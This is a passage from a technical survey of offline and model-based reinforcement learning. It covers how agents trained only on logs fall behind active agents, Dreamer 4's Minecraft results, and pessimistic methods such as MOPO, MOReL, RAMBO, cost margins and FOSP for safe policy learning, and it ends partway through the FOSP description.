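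In the *tandem* version, an active agent plays an Atari game and learns from its replay buffer. A passive agent with the same design learns from the same batches in the same order but never chooses an action. The only other difference is that the two networks start from different random weights.

The passive agent generally failed to learn adequately across 57 games. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of the recorded states on average. In about 12 of the games, the passive agent greatly overestimated the value of some actions, and its errors kept growing.

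Agents of this type estimate an action's value partly from their own estimates of later values, so the passive agent might do worse only because its errors compound. Ostrovski and colleagues tested this by training the passive agent towards the active agent's estimates instead. The overestimation went away, but most of the performance gap remained, so compounding errors had amplified the problem rather than caused it.

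The data seemed to matter more. The passive agent came closer to the active agent's performance when the active agent took more random actions. Randomness in the game itself, which sometimes repeated the previous action instead of the chosen one, made no substantial difference. A larger buffer mostly delayed the passive agent's decline.

In another version, the passive agent started as an exact copy of a trained active agent, whose policy was then frozen and used to generate unlimited new data. The copy's performance collapsed in all but the easiest games, even faster than in the frozen-buffer experiment. Even a large amount of data from a single policy contains few examples of actions that policy rarely takes. When the copy only had to predict the scores that followed each recorded action, its predictions became more accurate on the recorded data, but the behaviour based on them still collapsed.

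Ostrovski and colleagues then replaced some of the passive agent's training data with its own experience. In the four games they tested, replacing 10% to 20% of the data reduced the gap substantially, and replacing half closed it.

### The same comparison with a world model

There was some reason to hope that a world model would avoid this problem, because the effect of steering left doesn't depend on who is steering. A model learned from one agent's actions should therefore be useful to another. Chen and colleagues tested this in September 2025 with DreamerV3 on 31 simulated tasks, including walking, robot-arm manipulation and small arcade games. They trained each agent for a million steps and averaged the results over three random seeds.

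Their active and tandem agents followed the earlier design. They also added a "passive" agent, which is closer to ordinary learning from logs. It had the active agent's entire final buffer from the start and drew its own random batches from it. In one task, the agent had to move a ball from the top left of a maze to the bottom right. The table shows how well the data covered each agent's final path, using the cell counts mentioned earlier.

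| Agent | Training data | Median visits along its path | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Its own growing experience | 650 | Yes |
| Passive | The active agent's full buffer | 54.5 | No |
| Tandem | The active agent's exact batches, in order | 37 | No |

These counts partly reflect success, because an agent that keeps using a good route collects a lot of data about it. A step-by-step analysis shows more clearly what went wrong. The offline agents first turned the wrong way in a familiar part of the maze, where their model's error was still low. Chen and colleagues attribute this wrong turn to training in imagination, which they say had already damaged the policy by rewarding it for exploiting the model's mistakes. The turn took the agents into unfamiliar cells, where the model's errors grew and led to more bad actions. Sometimes the agents drifted back into familiar cells,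 but they soon left them again.

At one point, the passive agent's model reconstructed an image with the ball near the goal when the ball was actually far from it. An error like this could be dangerous in a safety filter, because the filter would keep approving actions based on the wrong situation.

The offline agents, especially the tandem agents, also did worse in many of the other tasks, and their models made larger errors during test episodes. They were overconfident too, predicting high rewards at the start of episodes that went badly. The active agent was also overconfident in a task where a robot arm had to pick up and place an object, with a prediction error larger than the true value.

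### When the world model is not the only problem

Chen and colleagues next tried to separate the effects of the world model and the policy. They gave each tandem agent an exact copy of the active agent's world model at every training step, so that only the policy differed. This helped to varying degrees, leaving a very small gap between the two agents for a one-legged hopping robot but a large gap for a four-legged one.

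They also gave passive agents the active agent's final world model and kept it frozen while the new policy trained, but this did not produce the same benefit. This may be because a frozen model's errors never change, so the policy can exploit them, whereas an active agent's model keeps changing as new data come in. Chen and colleagues suggest testing this by cutting off an active agent's new data halfway through training.

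The experiment matters for anyone who plans to reuse a world model. A model trained on an agent's own experience may have worked well for that agent, but a new policy trained inside the model will visit different states, so for the new policy that experience is another agent's log.

Starting from the same random weights as the active agent did not help the passive agents. In the tandem setting, where the agents also saw the same data in the same order, even a small difference in starting weights eventually led to a large difference in performance, although Chen and colleagues ran this check with only one random seed.

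### Why expert data alone did worse

People who collect robot data often record only skilled behaviour. To see what this leaves out, Chen and colleagues split the active agent's buffer in half. The later half was mostly successful runs, so they treated it as expert data. They trained one passive agent on this half, one on the earlier, clumsier half, and one on a random mixture of the same size.

The agent with only expert data did worst. Its model had a high error on test episodes, and the error tended to grow as training went on. Mixing in clumsier runs generally helped, because they covered more states. The maze was an exception because the active agent had learned to solve it early. Its later runs mostly repeated the same route, so the mixture was less varied than the early half alone.

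Hansen and Wang's planner did well after training on expert episodes, which seems to conflict with these results. But its model had already learned from varied data on 200 other tasks, while Chen and colleagues trained each model from scratch. Expert data may be enough to adapt a broadly trained model to a new task but work poorly as a model's only training data.

A robot experiment in *Beyond Validation Loss* (Sun, Simchowitz and Song, 2026) separates coverage from average skill more directly. It compared an earlier and a later version of a robot policy from the same training run. Their average success rates were similar, but the later version succeeded more reliably from easy starting positions, while the earlier one could succeed at least occasionally from more starting positions overall.

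They let both versions collect data, including failures, and trained a separate critic on each set to judge which of two actions was more likely to succeed. On the task of putting away a mug, the critic trained on the broader data was right in 58.9% of comparisons and the other in 54.7%. On threading a needle-like object, the figures were 53.4% and 52.1%. Guessing would score 50%, so neither critic would be much use as a safety check.

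### Data that narrow the gap

Chen and colleagues tested two remedies, both of which change the data and leave the learning method alone.

The simpler remedy is to collect exploration data. The researchers rewarded the active agent for visiting states where an ensemble of models disagreed, and had it train a separate policy for the task while exploring. Passive agents trained on these data generally did better than the active agent's task policy. In some tasks they matched an active agent that had pursued the task from the start.

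In harder tasks, though, pure exploration produced too much irrelevant data. A four-legged robot that has to learn to run gains little from thousands of ways of falling over. Combining both goals worked better:

reward = w × task reward + (1 − w) × ensemble disagreement

The best weight on disagreement was 0.5 for the running robot and 0.9 for the maze and the pick-and-place task, so a developer would have to find the best weight for each task by trial and error. Seeking out uncertain states can also be dangerous, and this reward has no penalty for harm, so in a physical environment it would need a limit like the one in ActSafe.

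The other remedy is to give the passive agent some experience of its own. Chen and colleagues let it collect 2,000 steps at regular intervals and add them to the buffer. Doing this every 20,000 steps added data equal to 10% of the original buffer, which was enough for the passive agent to match the active one. Adding only 1% made training unstable in some tasks, and a few of those agents did worse than agents with no data of their own. Performance seemed to rise after each small addition and then fall as the model overfitted to the unchanged buffer.

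Since some tasks needed less of this data than others, Chen and colleagues also designed a rule that collects it only when the agent seems to be on unfamiliar ground:

1. Every 5,000 steps, the agent runs its current policy for four test episodes.
2. It divides the model's average error in those episodes by the model's average error on data from the buffer.
3. If the ratio is above 1.35, the agent collects another 2,000 steps with its current policy and adds them to the buffer.

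For example, if the average error is 2 on the buffer and 3 in the test episodes, the ratio is 1.5, so the agent collects more data. Some tasks are harder to predict than others even in familiar states, so dividing by the error on the buffer lets one threshold work across tasks.

The rule performed about as well as the fixed 10% schedule but added only 5.67% on average. The amount ranged from nothing in two tasks to 20% in one where a robot arm had to reach a small target. On three tasks, lowering the threshold to 1.2 nearly doubled the amount of data with little benefit, while raising it to 2.0 made training less stable.

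### What these remedies leave open

The figure of about 6% excludes the test episodes. The rule requires 800 of them over a million training steps. At 500 steps each, the length of a maze episode, they would take 400,000 steps, about seven times as many as the agent adds to its buffer. These tests are harmless in a simulator, but on a physical robot each would run a policy that might be unsafe, and the agent would learn nothing from most of them. Chen and colleagues note that the tests could be less frequent and leave the search for a purely offline trigger to future work.

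The trigger could also miss the failures that matter most, because a rule based on average error is better at detecting long periods of high error than a sudden crash. In a game where the agent has to cross a busy road, one group of passive agents scored badly even though their models' average error was low. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because a collision sends the agent back to the start, a familiar state, before the errors can add up. The adaptive rule collected no data in this game.

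All 31 tasks were simulations, and the study measured task scores, not safety violations. An agent can miss a goal because it stopped somewhere safe, or reach it after hitting several obstacles. The results support the idea that logs lead to worse predictions and decisions under a new policy, but they don't show how many more accidents this would cause.

Passive agents sometimes learned faster than active ones because the logs gave them successful runs to study from the start of training, so they did not have to discover these themselves. In a simplified version of *Space Invaders*, they solved the task sooner and gained nothing from collecting their own data. For a safety-critical task, this could mean fewer dangerous attempts during learning, provided the policy's performance does not collapse later.

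### A strong agent trained only on logs

Dreamer 4, a successor to DreamerV3, provides the strongest evidence that logs can be enough for a difficult task. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it to play Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make tools in a large, randomly generated world. The task was to find a diamond, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

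The data were 2,541 hours of recorded play by paid contractors, or about 180 million video frames with the matching actions. Dreamer 4 never interacted with the game while it was learning. Its training had three phases:

1. The world model learned to predict the video from the players' actions.
2. A policy learned to imitate the players, using recordings in which they completed one of 20 relevant tasks, such as mining iron. The model also learned to predict when a task was complete.
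3. The policy practised in imagined rollouts, with a penalty for moving too far from the imitation policy.

In the second phase, the world model kept learning from a random sample of all the recordings, not just the successful ones. Hafner and colleagues did this to avoid optimistic predictions, a fault that Xu and colleagues addressed with constructed failures.

They then tested the agent in 1,000 hour-long games, each in a new world. The table compares the agent with the imitation policy from the second phase and with a policy that learned to imitate the players without a world model.

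| Item obtained | Imitation without a world model | Imitation with the world model | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ore | 26.5% | 62.9% | 66.7% |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6% | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |

Most of the improvement on the easier items came from what the network learned by predicting video, while practice in imagination mattered more for the harder ones. This practice raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe by 12 percentage points and led to the only diamonds, in 7 of 1,000 games. When the agent succeeded, it also got the iron pickaxe sooner, after 13.3 minutes instead of 17.0. The policy therefore improved on imitation without any chance to correct its model.

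This seems to contradict Ostrovski and colleagues, who conjectured that learning control from almost any fixed dataset is unstable. But they allowed for exceptions when the learner is strongly restrained, as it is by the penalty in Dreamer 4's third phase. In Ross and Bagnell's bound, recordings of many people playing in many worlds lower c(π′) because they are more likely to cover a good policy. Staying close to the players' behaviour should also keep c(π̂) low. The passive agents in Chen and colleagues' study had neither advantage, since they learned from a single agent's buffer and had no such penalty.

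Broad recordings also helped the model predict the effects of actions in places for which it had no recorded actions. In a separate experiment, Hafner and colleagues trained a model on video from the whole game but included the players' actions only for the ordinary landscape. They then tested it in two other regions, one full of lava and the other of black towers. Its predictions there achieved 76% to 80% of the improvement that came from having the actions for every region, depending on the measure of image quality. A model that had never seen video of the lava region made poor predictions when it started from there, so lacking video of a region harmed predictions much more than lacking only the recorded actions.

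To test more directly how the model responds to actions, a person tried to complete 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or rowing a boat. The person completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier model of the game. The earlier model tended to fill in large structures after the player had placed only a few blocks, presumably because this usually happens next in the recordings.

These results do not show that logs are as good as the agent's own experience. Hafner and colleagues did not train a version of Dreamer 4 that could also play the game, so there is no controlled comparison. DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds from about 1,400 hours of its own play, without human data, but it had simplified commands for making tools and could read its inventory directly.

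The success rates also count items, not deaths or damage, and a player who falls into lava can start again. A success rate of 0.7% is an achievement in Minecraft, but a robot that failed at the hardest part of its job 99.3% of the time would need to fail very safely. Dreamer 4's model uses only the last 9.6 seconds, so a hazard that has been out of sight for longer may disappear from its predictions. Items in the predicted inventory also sometimes change for no reason. Hafner and colleagues suggest adding long-term memory and small amounts of corrective data from the agent's own play.

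## Planning cautiously where the logs are thin

An agent that has only logs cannot collect the corrective data that Hafner and colleagues suggest. It can instead treat actions that the logs cover poorly as worse or more dangerous than its model predicts, which researchers call *pessimism* or conservatism. Dreamer 4 is cautious in a related way, because its penalty keeps the policy close to the behavior of the people who made the recordings. Other methods let the policy differ more from the one that collected the logs, as long as the model seems reliable where the policies differ.

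### Charging the policy for uncertainty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, make a policy pay for going where the model may be wrong. They train it on imagined rollouts with the reward

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

where u estimates the model's error for that state and action. Here λ is a fixed price, unlike the multiplier in SafeDreamer and LAMBDA, which changes with the safety cost.

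The penalised total is a lower bound on the policy's true total reward if two conditions hold. Rewards must stay between −R and R, and u must be at least as large as the model's L1 error for *every* state and action. The proof adapts the earlier bound on a fixed policy's cost:

1. A prediction with L1 error e can make the expected future reward wrong by at most e × R/(1 − γ). This is double the figure for cost, because rewards can be negative as well as positive.
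2. As before, the gap between the predicted and true totals is γ times the discounted sum of these one-step mistakes, but now over the states that the policy visits in the model.
3. If λ = γR/(1 − γ), the penalty at each step is at least as large as the possible overestimate, so the true total cannot be lower than the penalised one.

The second step is what makes the bound useful offline, because a developer with only logs can add up the penalties during imagined rollouts.

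If J is now a policy's true total reward and U its total discounted uncertainty in the model, the best penalised policy π̂ satisfies, for any alternative π′,

J(π̂) ≥ J(π′) − 2λ U(π′)

Ross and Bagnell's guarantee for the batch method includes a coverage factor for the learned policy, which can become very large if that policy exploits errors in the model. MOPO's guarantee has no such factor, because MOPO penalizes policies that exploit uncertain predictions. The policy that collected the logs should incur little penalty, so the learned policy should do at least about as well as that one.

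In theory, the penalty is large. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, λ is 99, so an L1 error of 0.01 lowers the reward by 0.99, almost as much as the largest reward a step can bring. In practice, Yu and colleagues let the user choose λ. For u they use the largest standard deviation that any model in an ensemble predicts, and they acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee.

The largest predicted standard deviation also measures something different from ensemble disagreement. In the earlier example, all five models gave the Car a 0.5 chance of entering a hazard on the wet floor, while their predictions for the reverse turn ranged from 0.05 to 0.95. One of the reverse-turn predictions was also 0.5, so the largest predicted standard deviation is 0.5 for both moves. Both would get the same penalty, although the models disagree only about the reverse turn. According to the overview *Deep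 Reinforcement Learning* (2026), methods of this type now typically use disagreement.

Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on simulated robots. In one task, the logs showed a two-legged robot running, and the new reward also favoured jumping. The best logged episode scored 1,809 under the new reward, a policy trained in the model without a penalty scored 2,971, and MOPO scored 4,017. MOPO did much worse with logs of a one-legged hopping robot, half of which came from a fully trained policy. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert 100, imitating the logs scored 111.9, training without the penalty scored 56.0, and MOPO scored 23.7, so caution seems to have made things worse here. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also criticises MOPO for often failing to recover expert performance even when the logs contain it.

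### Turning the unknown into a dead end

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a cutoff instead of a graded penalty. It trains four models and measures the largest distance between any two of their predictions for a given state and action. If the distance is above a threshold, that state-action pair counts as unknown. Inside the learned model, every unknown action leads to a state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and which gives a large negative reward at every step. This teaches the policy to avoid unfamiliar situations, but HALT exists only in the model, so it does not stop a real robot that ends up in one.

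A policy's value in this altered model can exceed its true value only through errors in the part that counts as known, or in the predicted starting states. The price is that the agent may miss a better policy that passes through unknown territory. If the best policy first enters it at step T, the loss from avoiding it is at most

2R/(1 − γ) × γᵀ

because nothing changes before step T, and afterwards the two futures can differ by at most the full range of possible values. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, that range is 200. The loss is at most 73 if the best policy enters unknown territory at step 100, and at most 1.3 if it enters at step 500.

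MOPO would let the Car cross a narrow strip of unfamiliar floor with a small penalty, whereas MOReL would rule the crossing out. Yu and colleagues see the freedom to take a few risky steps and return as an advantage of MOPO. It is an advantage for safety only if the agent can recover from a bad step.

In Kidambi and colleagues' experiments, a policy trained without safeguards often improved at first and then got worse after a few hundred updates. MOReL improved steadily, and its policies never did substantially worse in the real simulator than in the altered model. Its results still depended on which policy had produced the logs. A four-legged robot scored 3,663 with data from a partly trained policy, but only 1,001 with the same amount of data from a random one.

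*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this idea. Its method ends an imagined rollout when the rollout leaves the region the data support, which is equivalent to MOReL with a HALT state that gives zero reward. The same rule would not work for safety cost, because a rollout that ends early adds no further cost, so regions outside the data would look safe. For safety cost, HALT must assign the highest possible cost at every step.

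### Training the model against the policy

Uncertainty estimates for neural networks can be unreliable, so Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, do without them. Their method, RAMBO, sets up a game in which the policy tries to earn a high reward in the model, while the model changes its predictions to make that reward as low as possible. The model also has to keep fitting the logs. It minimises

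λ V(π) − log-likelihood of the logged outcomes

where V(π) is the policy's value in the model. Where the logs contain plenty of data, changing a prediction would make the fit much worse, so the model stays accurate. Where they contain almost none, the model is free to predict bad outcomes. The policy's value under the worst model that fits the logs closely is, with high probability, a lower bound on its true value. In practice, RAMBO only approximates that worst model, by alternating between updates to the policy and updates to the model.

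Across 12 sets of logs from simulated running and hopping robots, RAMBO scored a total of 826, compared with 694 without the adversarial updates. It did badly on six sets of logs from a four-legged robot navigating mazes, scoring a total of 67, while the best method without a world model scored 378. Rigter and colleagues suggest that policies trained in a model may be too aggressive and collide with the walls.

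### Adding a margin to predicted cost

MOPO, MOReL and RAMBO all guard against overestimating reward, but this does not enforce a safety constraint. If the drivers in the logs often cut through a hazard, the model can predict the result confidently, so the uncertainty penalty is close to zero and the dangerous route keeps almost all of its reward.

A reward penalty can also leave an uncertain route in first place. Suppose the cost limit is 25 and the Car has two routes to choose from:

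| | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward | 30 | 18 |
| Predicted cost | 20 | 15 |
| Uncertainty about the cost (standard deviation) | 10 | 1 |
| Reward minus 0.5 per unit of uncertainty | 25 | 17.5 |
| Cost plus two standard deviations | 40 | 17 |

If the planner applies only the reward penalty, both routes satisfy the cost limit and it chooses the short one. If it also adds two standard deviations to the predicted cost, only the long route satisfies the limit.

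The general form is

c̃(s, a) = c(s, a) + β u(s, a)

and MOPO's proof works here with the signs reversed. If costs lie between 0 and C, u is never smaller than the model's L1 error, and β = γC/(2(1 − γ)), then a policy's true total cost is at most its padded total. LAMBDA's rule of using the highest of five cost estimates is a looser version of the same idea.

A margin also repairs the earlier example, in which a planner had to choose among 50 well-covered plans with a true risk of 0.05 and 50 poorly covered plans with a true risk of 0.15. The typical errors were 0.01 and 0.06, so a margin of two standard deviations adds 0.02 to the first group and 0.12 to the second:

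| | Well-covered plans | Poorly covered plans |
|---|---|---|
| Average lowest estimate without a margin | 0.028 | 0.015 |
| Average lowest estimate with a margin | 0.048 | 0.135 |

The planner now picks a poorly covered plan about 0.5% of the time, down from 65%, and the average true risk of the chosen plan falls from about 0.115 to 0.05.

Even so, the selected plan's estimate of 0.048 is slightly below the true risk. The lowest of 50 estimates is typically about 2.25 standard deviations too low, so a margin of two standard deviations is slightly too small. A margin wide enough for one plan may be too narrow for a plan selected by a search, and a more thorough search needs a wider margin.

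A margin with a full guarantee can be too wide to use. With C = 1, γ = 0.99 and an L1 error of 0.01 everywhere, it adds 49.5 to the predicted total of every policy. Under a limit of 25, the agent would have to reject every policy, even one that never causes harm. Practical methods therefore use narrower margins, which lack the full guarantee.

### Cost limits with a fixed set of logs

Researchers usually test offline methods with cost limits on DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), a collection of logs for 38 simulated tasks, including driving and Safety-Gymnasium's robots. A policy counts as safe if its average cost per episode does not exceed the limit. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) points out that such a policy may still be unsafe in some states. The limits also vary between papers. *Online Optimization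 for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a limit of 5 for every method, while *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages results over three limits, which could hide a failure at the strictest one.

Some of these methods use a form of cost margin without a world model. CPQ, described in *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025), estimates later costs pessimistically and learns the value of rewards only from cases it classifies as safe. *Model-Based Diffusion Sampling for Predictive Control in Offline Decision Making* (2025) presents a planner that has a learned model, draws 16 candidate plans, and uses learned reward and cost functions. A user can make this planner more or less cautious without retraining it by changing the weight on cost.

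A cost predictor has to learn from examples of harm, and a careful agent's logs contain few of them. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) address this problem with PROCO, a method presented in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*. They train on Safety-Gymnasium logs that contain either no violations or at most 100 unsafe steps, and set the cost limit at zero.

Such logs can be misleading even when every step in them is safe. Suppose a person supervises the Car while it collects data and always stops it 20 cm from a hazard. At full speed, the Car needs 30 cm to brake. The last recorded state has a cost of zero, but without the supervisor a collision would be unavoidable. Xue and colleagues call such a state *infeasible*, and PROCO tries to find these states before the policy reaches them:

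1. A large language model reads a description of the task and its safety rule, then writes a cost function that is stricter than the rule. For the Car, it might label everything within 15 cm of a hazard as unsafe.
2. The developer's program checks this function against the logs. It must label every known unsafe state as unsafe, without labelling too many or too few of the safe ones that way. If it fails, the language model tries again.
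3. An ensemble of world models learns from the logs and generates imagined rollouts, with some noise added to the policy's actions. PROCO keeps only the rollouts in which a violation occurs.
4. A critic learns, for each state, whether the agent can still avoid every future violation. For the imagined steps, it assumes the worst next state that any model in the ensemble predicts.
5. An existing offline safety method trains the policy with these labels and rollouts.

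The strict cost function adds a margin and also allows shorter rollouts. From 20 cm away, the imagined Car now has to travel only 5 cm before it counts as unsafe, so model errors have less time to build up.

Xue and colleagues report that, on logs with no violations, PROCO improved safety by over 400% compared with imitation and with the methods it was added to. This figure covers only safety and is relative, so it does not show how much reward the policies gave up or whether the remaining violations would be acceptable on a real robot.

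PROCO simulates its failures, so it avoids the deliberate crashes that CureWM would need. But someone still has to know about a danger to describe it, and if the logs contain no unsafe steps, the first check in step 2 has nothing to test. The method's strongest guarantee also requires the ensemble's predictions to include the true next state for every state and action, which Xue and colleagues say is rarely the case.

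### When the margin fails

How well a margin works depends on how accurate the uncertainty estimate is. If the ensemble in the 100-plan example underestimates its error for the poorly covered plans by half, the planner chooses one of them about 16% of the time. If its uncertainty estimate is equally small for both groups, the margin raises all the estimates equally and the figure returns to 65%. This could happen if all the models have lost the same hazard from their internal state. A margin also wouldn't correct the error in the drug example, which came from confounding.

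The developer also has to choose the width of the margin. Testing several widths in a hospital or on a public road would require the kind of trials that learning from logs was supposed to avoid. Rigter and colleagues ran RAMBO with three combinations of settings, tested the resulting policies in the simulator and reported the best result for each set of logs. They note that most offline methods with a learned model also use a limited amount of such tuning. Benchmark scores can therefore depend on test results that a developer with only logs would not have.

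The RAMBO paper also tests choosing the settings without any trials, by checking whether the critic's estimates stay stable and reasonably small during training. RAMBO's total score fell only from 826 to 786, but one robot's score with random data dropped from 11.5 to 0.2. None of these scores measures safety violations, and a small drop in the average could hide a serious safety failure.

Too wide a margin can rule out every plan, including acceptable ones. If the risk limit in the 100-plan example is 0.06, all 50 well-covered plans are truly acceptable. With a margin of two standard deviations, about eight of them pass. With a margin of five, the agent almost never finds a plan that passes.

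Caution can also favour unsafe behaviour if that is what the logs contain. Suppose the cost limit is 25, and the driver in the logs always took a shortcut with a cost of 30. The model's uncertainty about the shortcut is small, so the padded cost is 31. A detour has a true cost of 5, but the logs barely cover it. The model predicts a cost of 8 with a standard deviation of 12, which gives a padded cost of 32. Both routes exceed the limit, so a planner that falls back on the lowest cost, as SafeDreamer's does, will take the shortcut. MOPO's guarantee has the same weakness, because a policy that does at least as well as the collecting policy can still be dangerous if the collecting policy was. When no plan meets the limit, an agent that can stop safely should do so instead of taking the plan with the lowest cost.

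### Failure with a perfect model

If uncertainty penalties work by correcting for model errors, a perfect model should need no penalty. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by replacing the learned model with the simulator itself. With no model error, all such methods' penalties become zero. The table shows results for MOBILE, a leading method with an uncertainty penalty, on the scale where an expert scores 100. RAVL is Sims and colleagues' own method.

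| Robot and source of logs | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, perfect model | RAVL, perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner, partly trained policy | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| One-legged hopper, partly trained policy | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Two-legged walker, partly trained and expert policies | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

The problem comes from short rollouts. To limit compounding errors, these methods start each rollout from a logged state and stop after a few steps (two or five in RAMBO). The critic has to estimate the value of all later steps, and it learns a state's value by adding the reward for one step to its own estimate of the next state's value.

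Suppose the logs cover the floor up to 5 metres from the Car's starting point. The Car moves at most 10 cm per step and each rollout lasts five steps, so a spot 5.5 metres away can appear only at the end of a rollout. The critic uses that spot's value to update the value of the state before it, but never updates the spot's own value, because no rollout continues from there. If the untrained network gives the spot a value of 1,000, the state before it gets a value of about 990 and the state before that about 980, so the policy learns to drive to a spot whose true value is zero.

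Sims and colleagues call these *edge-of-reach* states. An agent that gathers its own experience would eventually reach them and find out what happens there, but an agent with only logs cannot.

They confirmed the explanation in a simple task in which a point moves on a plane. They trained the policy with the true dynamics, but with rollouts of 10 steps instead of the full 30. The policy improved at first, then began moving to an arbitrary spot at the edge regardless of the reward. Giving the critic correct values for edge-of-reach states solved the problem, although these made up only 0.4% of the states in training.

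RAVL trains several critics and updates each one with the lowest of their estimates for the next state, without penalizing model uncertainty. The critics' estimates differ most at edge-of-reach states, because training never corrects the values there, so using the lowest estimate keeps the policy from being drawn to those states. With learned models, RAVL roughly matched the best existing methods.

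The older penalties seem to have worked partly by accident. Model uncertainty tends to be high far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also lie, so penalizing uncertainty also discourages the agent from visiting those states. If a developer improves the world model, the penalty shrinks and the agent may get worse. Model errors still matter, though. Sims and colleagues note that learned models are very accurate on these benchmarks, and that other environments may need protection against both model errors and edge-of-reach states.

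They studied only reward, but a cost critic could fail in the same way, by underestimating the cost of an edge-of-reach state and never correcting the estimate. The equivalent remedy would be to use the highest of several cost estimates. However, Latyshev and colleagues found that in SPOWL this overestimated costs and produced worse policies, so the remedy may not transfer easily from reward to cost.

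### Whether caution goes too far

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) argues that penalties for uncertainty can keep an agent stuck in mediocre behaviour. In its simplest example, an agent chooses between two levers, and the logs contain only pulls of the first, which gives a reward half the time. If the penalty is large enough, the agent pulls that lever forever, however good the other one is.

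Suppose the agent has 100 pulls and can find the better lever by trying the unknown one ten times. If the unknown lever pays out 90% of the time, the agent wins about 90 times, 40 more than the cautious agent's 50. If it pays out only 10% of the time, the agent wins about 46 times, 4 fewer than the cautious agent.

Ni and colleagues' method, NEUBAY, trains a policy to perform well on average across an ensemble of plausible models, instead of optimizing for the worst one. The policy has a memory, so once deployed it can use its past observations to identify which model is closest to reality and adapt.

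Without a penalty, NEUBAY needs another way to keep the critic from overestimating, so it uses long rollouts, often 64 to 512 steps. At γ = 0.99, the critic's estimate at the end of a rollout carries 95% of its full weight after 5 steps, 53% after 64, and less than 1% after 512. Versions with short rollouts failed because of severe overestimation, which fits Sims and colleagues' findings. To control compounding errors, NEUBAY stops a rollout when the ensemble disagrees too much. It therefore still uses uncertainty, but to decide how far to trust the model rather than to penalize the policy.

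Across 33 sets of logs, NEUBAY was about as good as the leading conservative methods and set new records on seven. It did best with low-quality logs and with medium-quality logs that had moderate coverage. A careful driver's logs are high-quality but narrow, and this approach has not shown its main advantage on logs like these.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Making Offline RL Online*, propose a milder form of caution. Their method, CoWorld, trains a second agent in a simulator of a related task and lowers the offline critic's estimate only when it is higher than the second agent's. On six robot-arm tasks, CoWorld earned an average reward of 4,241, compared with 2,730 for a version of Dreamer designed for logs. But a Dreamer agent trained in the simulator and then on the logs reached 3,781, so much of the improvement may come from the simulator. CoWorld can't be used without a simulator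 of a similar task.

These results measure reward, but the case for less caution is weaker when a mistake causes harm. If each pull of the unknown lever had a 10% chance of injuring someone, ten trial pulls would have a 65% chance of causing at least one injury. Averaging over models can also hide one that predicts danger, as in the LAMBDA example.

A designer can make the agent more cautious about cost than about reward. The agent could average the models' reward predictions but add a margin to their cost predictions, so that it tries unfamiliar actions only when even a pessimistic estimate of the harm is acceptable. NEUBAY's advantage with the levers comes from what it tries after deployment, when it can learn from its own experience as well as the logs.

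## Moving from logs to the agent's own experience

An agent can also use both sources in turn. Logs make its first attempts less clumsy than a random policy's, and its own experience can then correct what the logs got wrong. Developers usually go through four stages:

1. They train the world model, the critics and the policy on logs, with some form of caution such as a penalty for uncertainty.
2. They let the policy act under extra limits, for example at low speed, in a closed-off area or with a person ready to stop it.
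3. The agent stores what happens, including any safety costs.
4. It updates the model, critics and policy with the logs and the new data, then returns to stage 2, perhaps with looser limits.

### The first steps beyond the logs

The policy is most dangerous when it first leaves the states in the logs, because its cost predictor is untested there. Suppose the Car's logs come from a careful driver who never went fast near a hazard. During offline training, a penalty keeps the policy close to the driver's behaviour. The developer then relaxes the penalty, because the policy could hardly improve on the driver otherwise. The policy now favours whatever the model rates highest, which may be a fast route between two hazards. The model predicts a low cost for this route because the logs contain no example of a fast Car failing to turn in time, and the prediction isn't tested until the Car drives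 the route.

If the developer refits the model after every episode, one collision may be enough to correct it. But if 100 cars use the same policy for a day before the next refit, all 100 can make the same mistake.

The new data may also be too scarce to have much effect. With a million logged steps and 1,000 new ones, a random batch of 1,024 steps contains about one new step. Drawing half of each batch from the new data would make each new step count about 500 times as much. Training only on the new data would make each one count even more, but the model could then forget what it learned from the logs. Chen and colleagues' passive agents caught up once their own data equalled 10% of the original buffer, though that result was about task scores, not accidents.

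### FOSP: learning a cautious policy from logs

Cao, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *FOSP*, designed a method for this transition. FOSP (Fine-tuning Offline Safe Policy) uses DreamerV3's world model with an added cost head, as SafeDreamer does. Its offline stage works like this:

1. The world model learns from the logs and generates 15-step imagined rollouts.
2. Critics learn to estimate later reward and cost. A separate network estimates the value of each state, so that these estimates depend less on how the critics rate unfamiliar actions. The critics also learn directly from logged rewards, because the model's predicted rewards may be poor at first.
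3. Another network estimates u, the probability that the policy will eventually break the safety rule from a given state.
4. The policy imitates the logged actions, but gives each one a different weight:

w = (1 − u) · exp(β₁Aʳ) + u · exp(−β₂Aᶜ)

Here Aʳ is how much more reward the action is expected to bring than the policy's usual behaviour in that state, and Aᶜ is the same difference for cost. Cao and colleagues set both β₁ and β₂ to 10.

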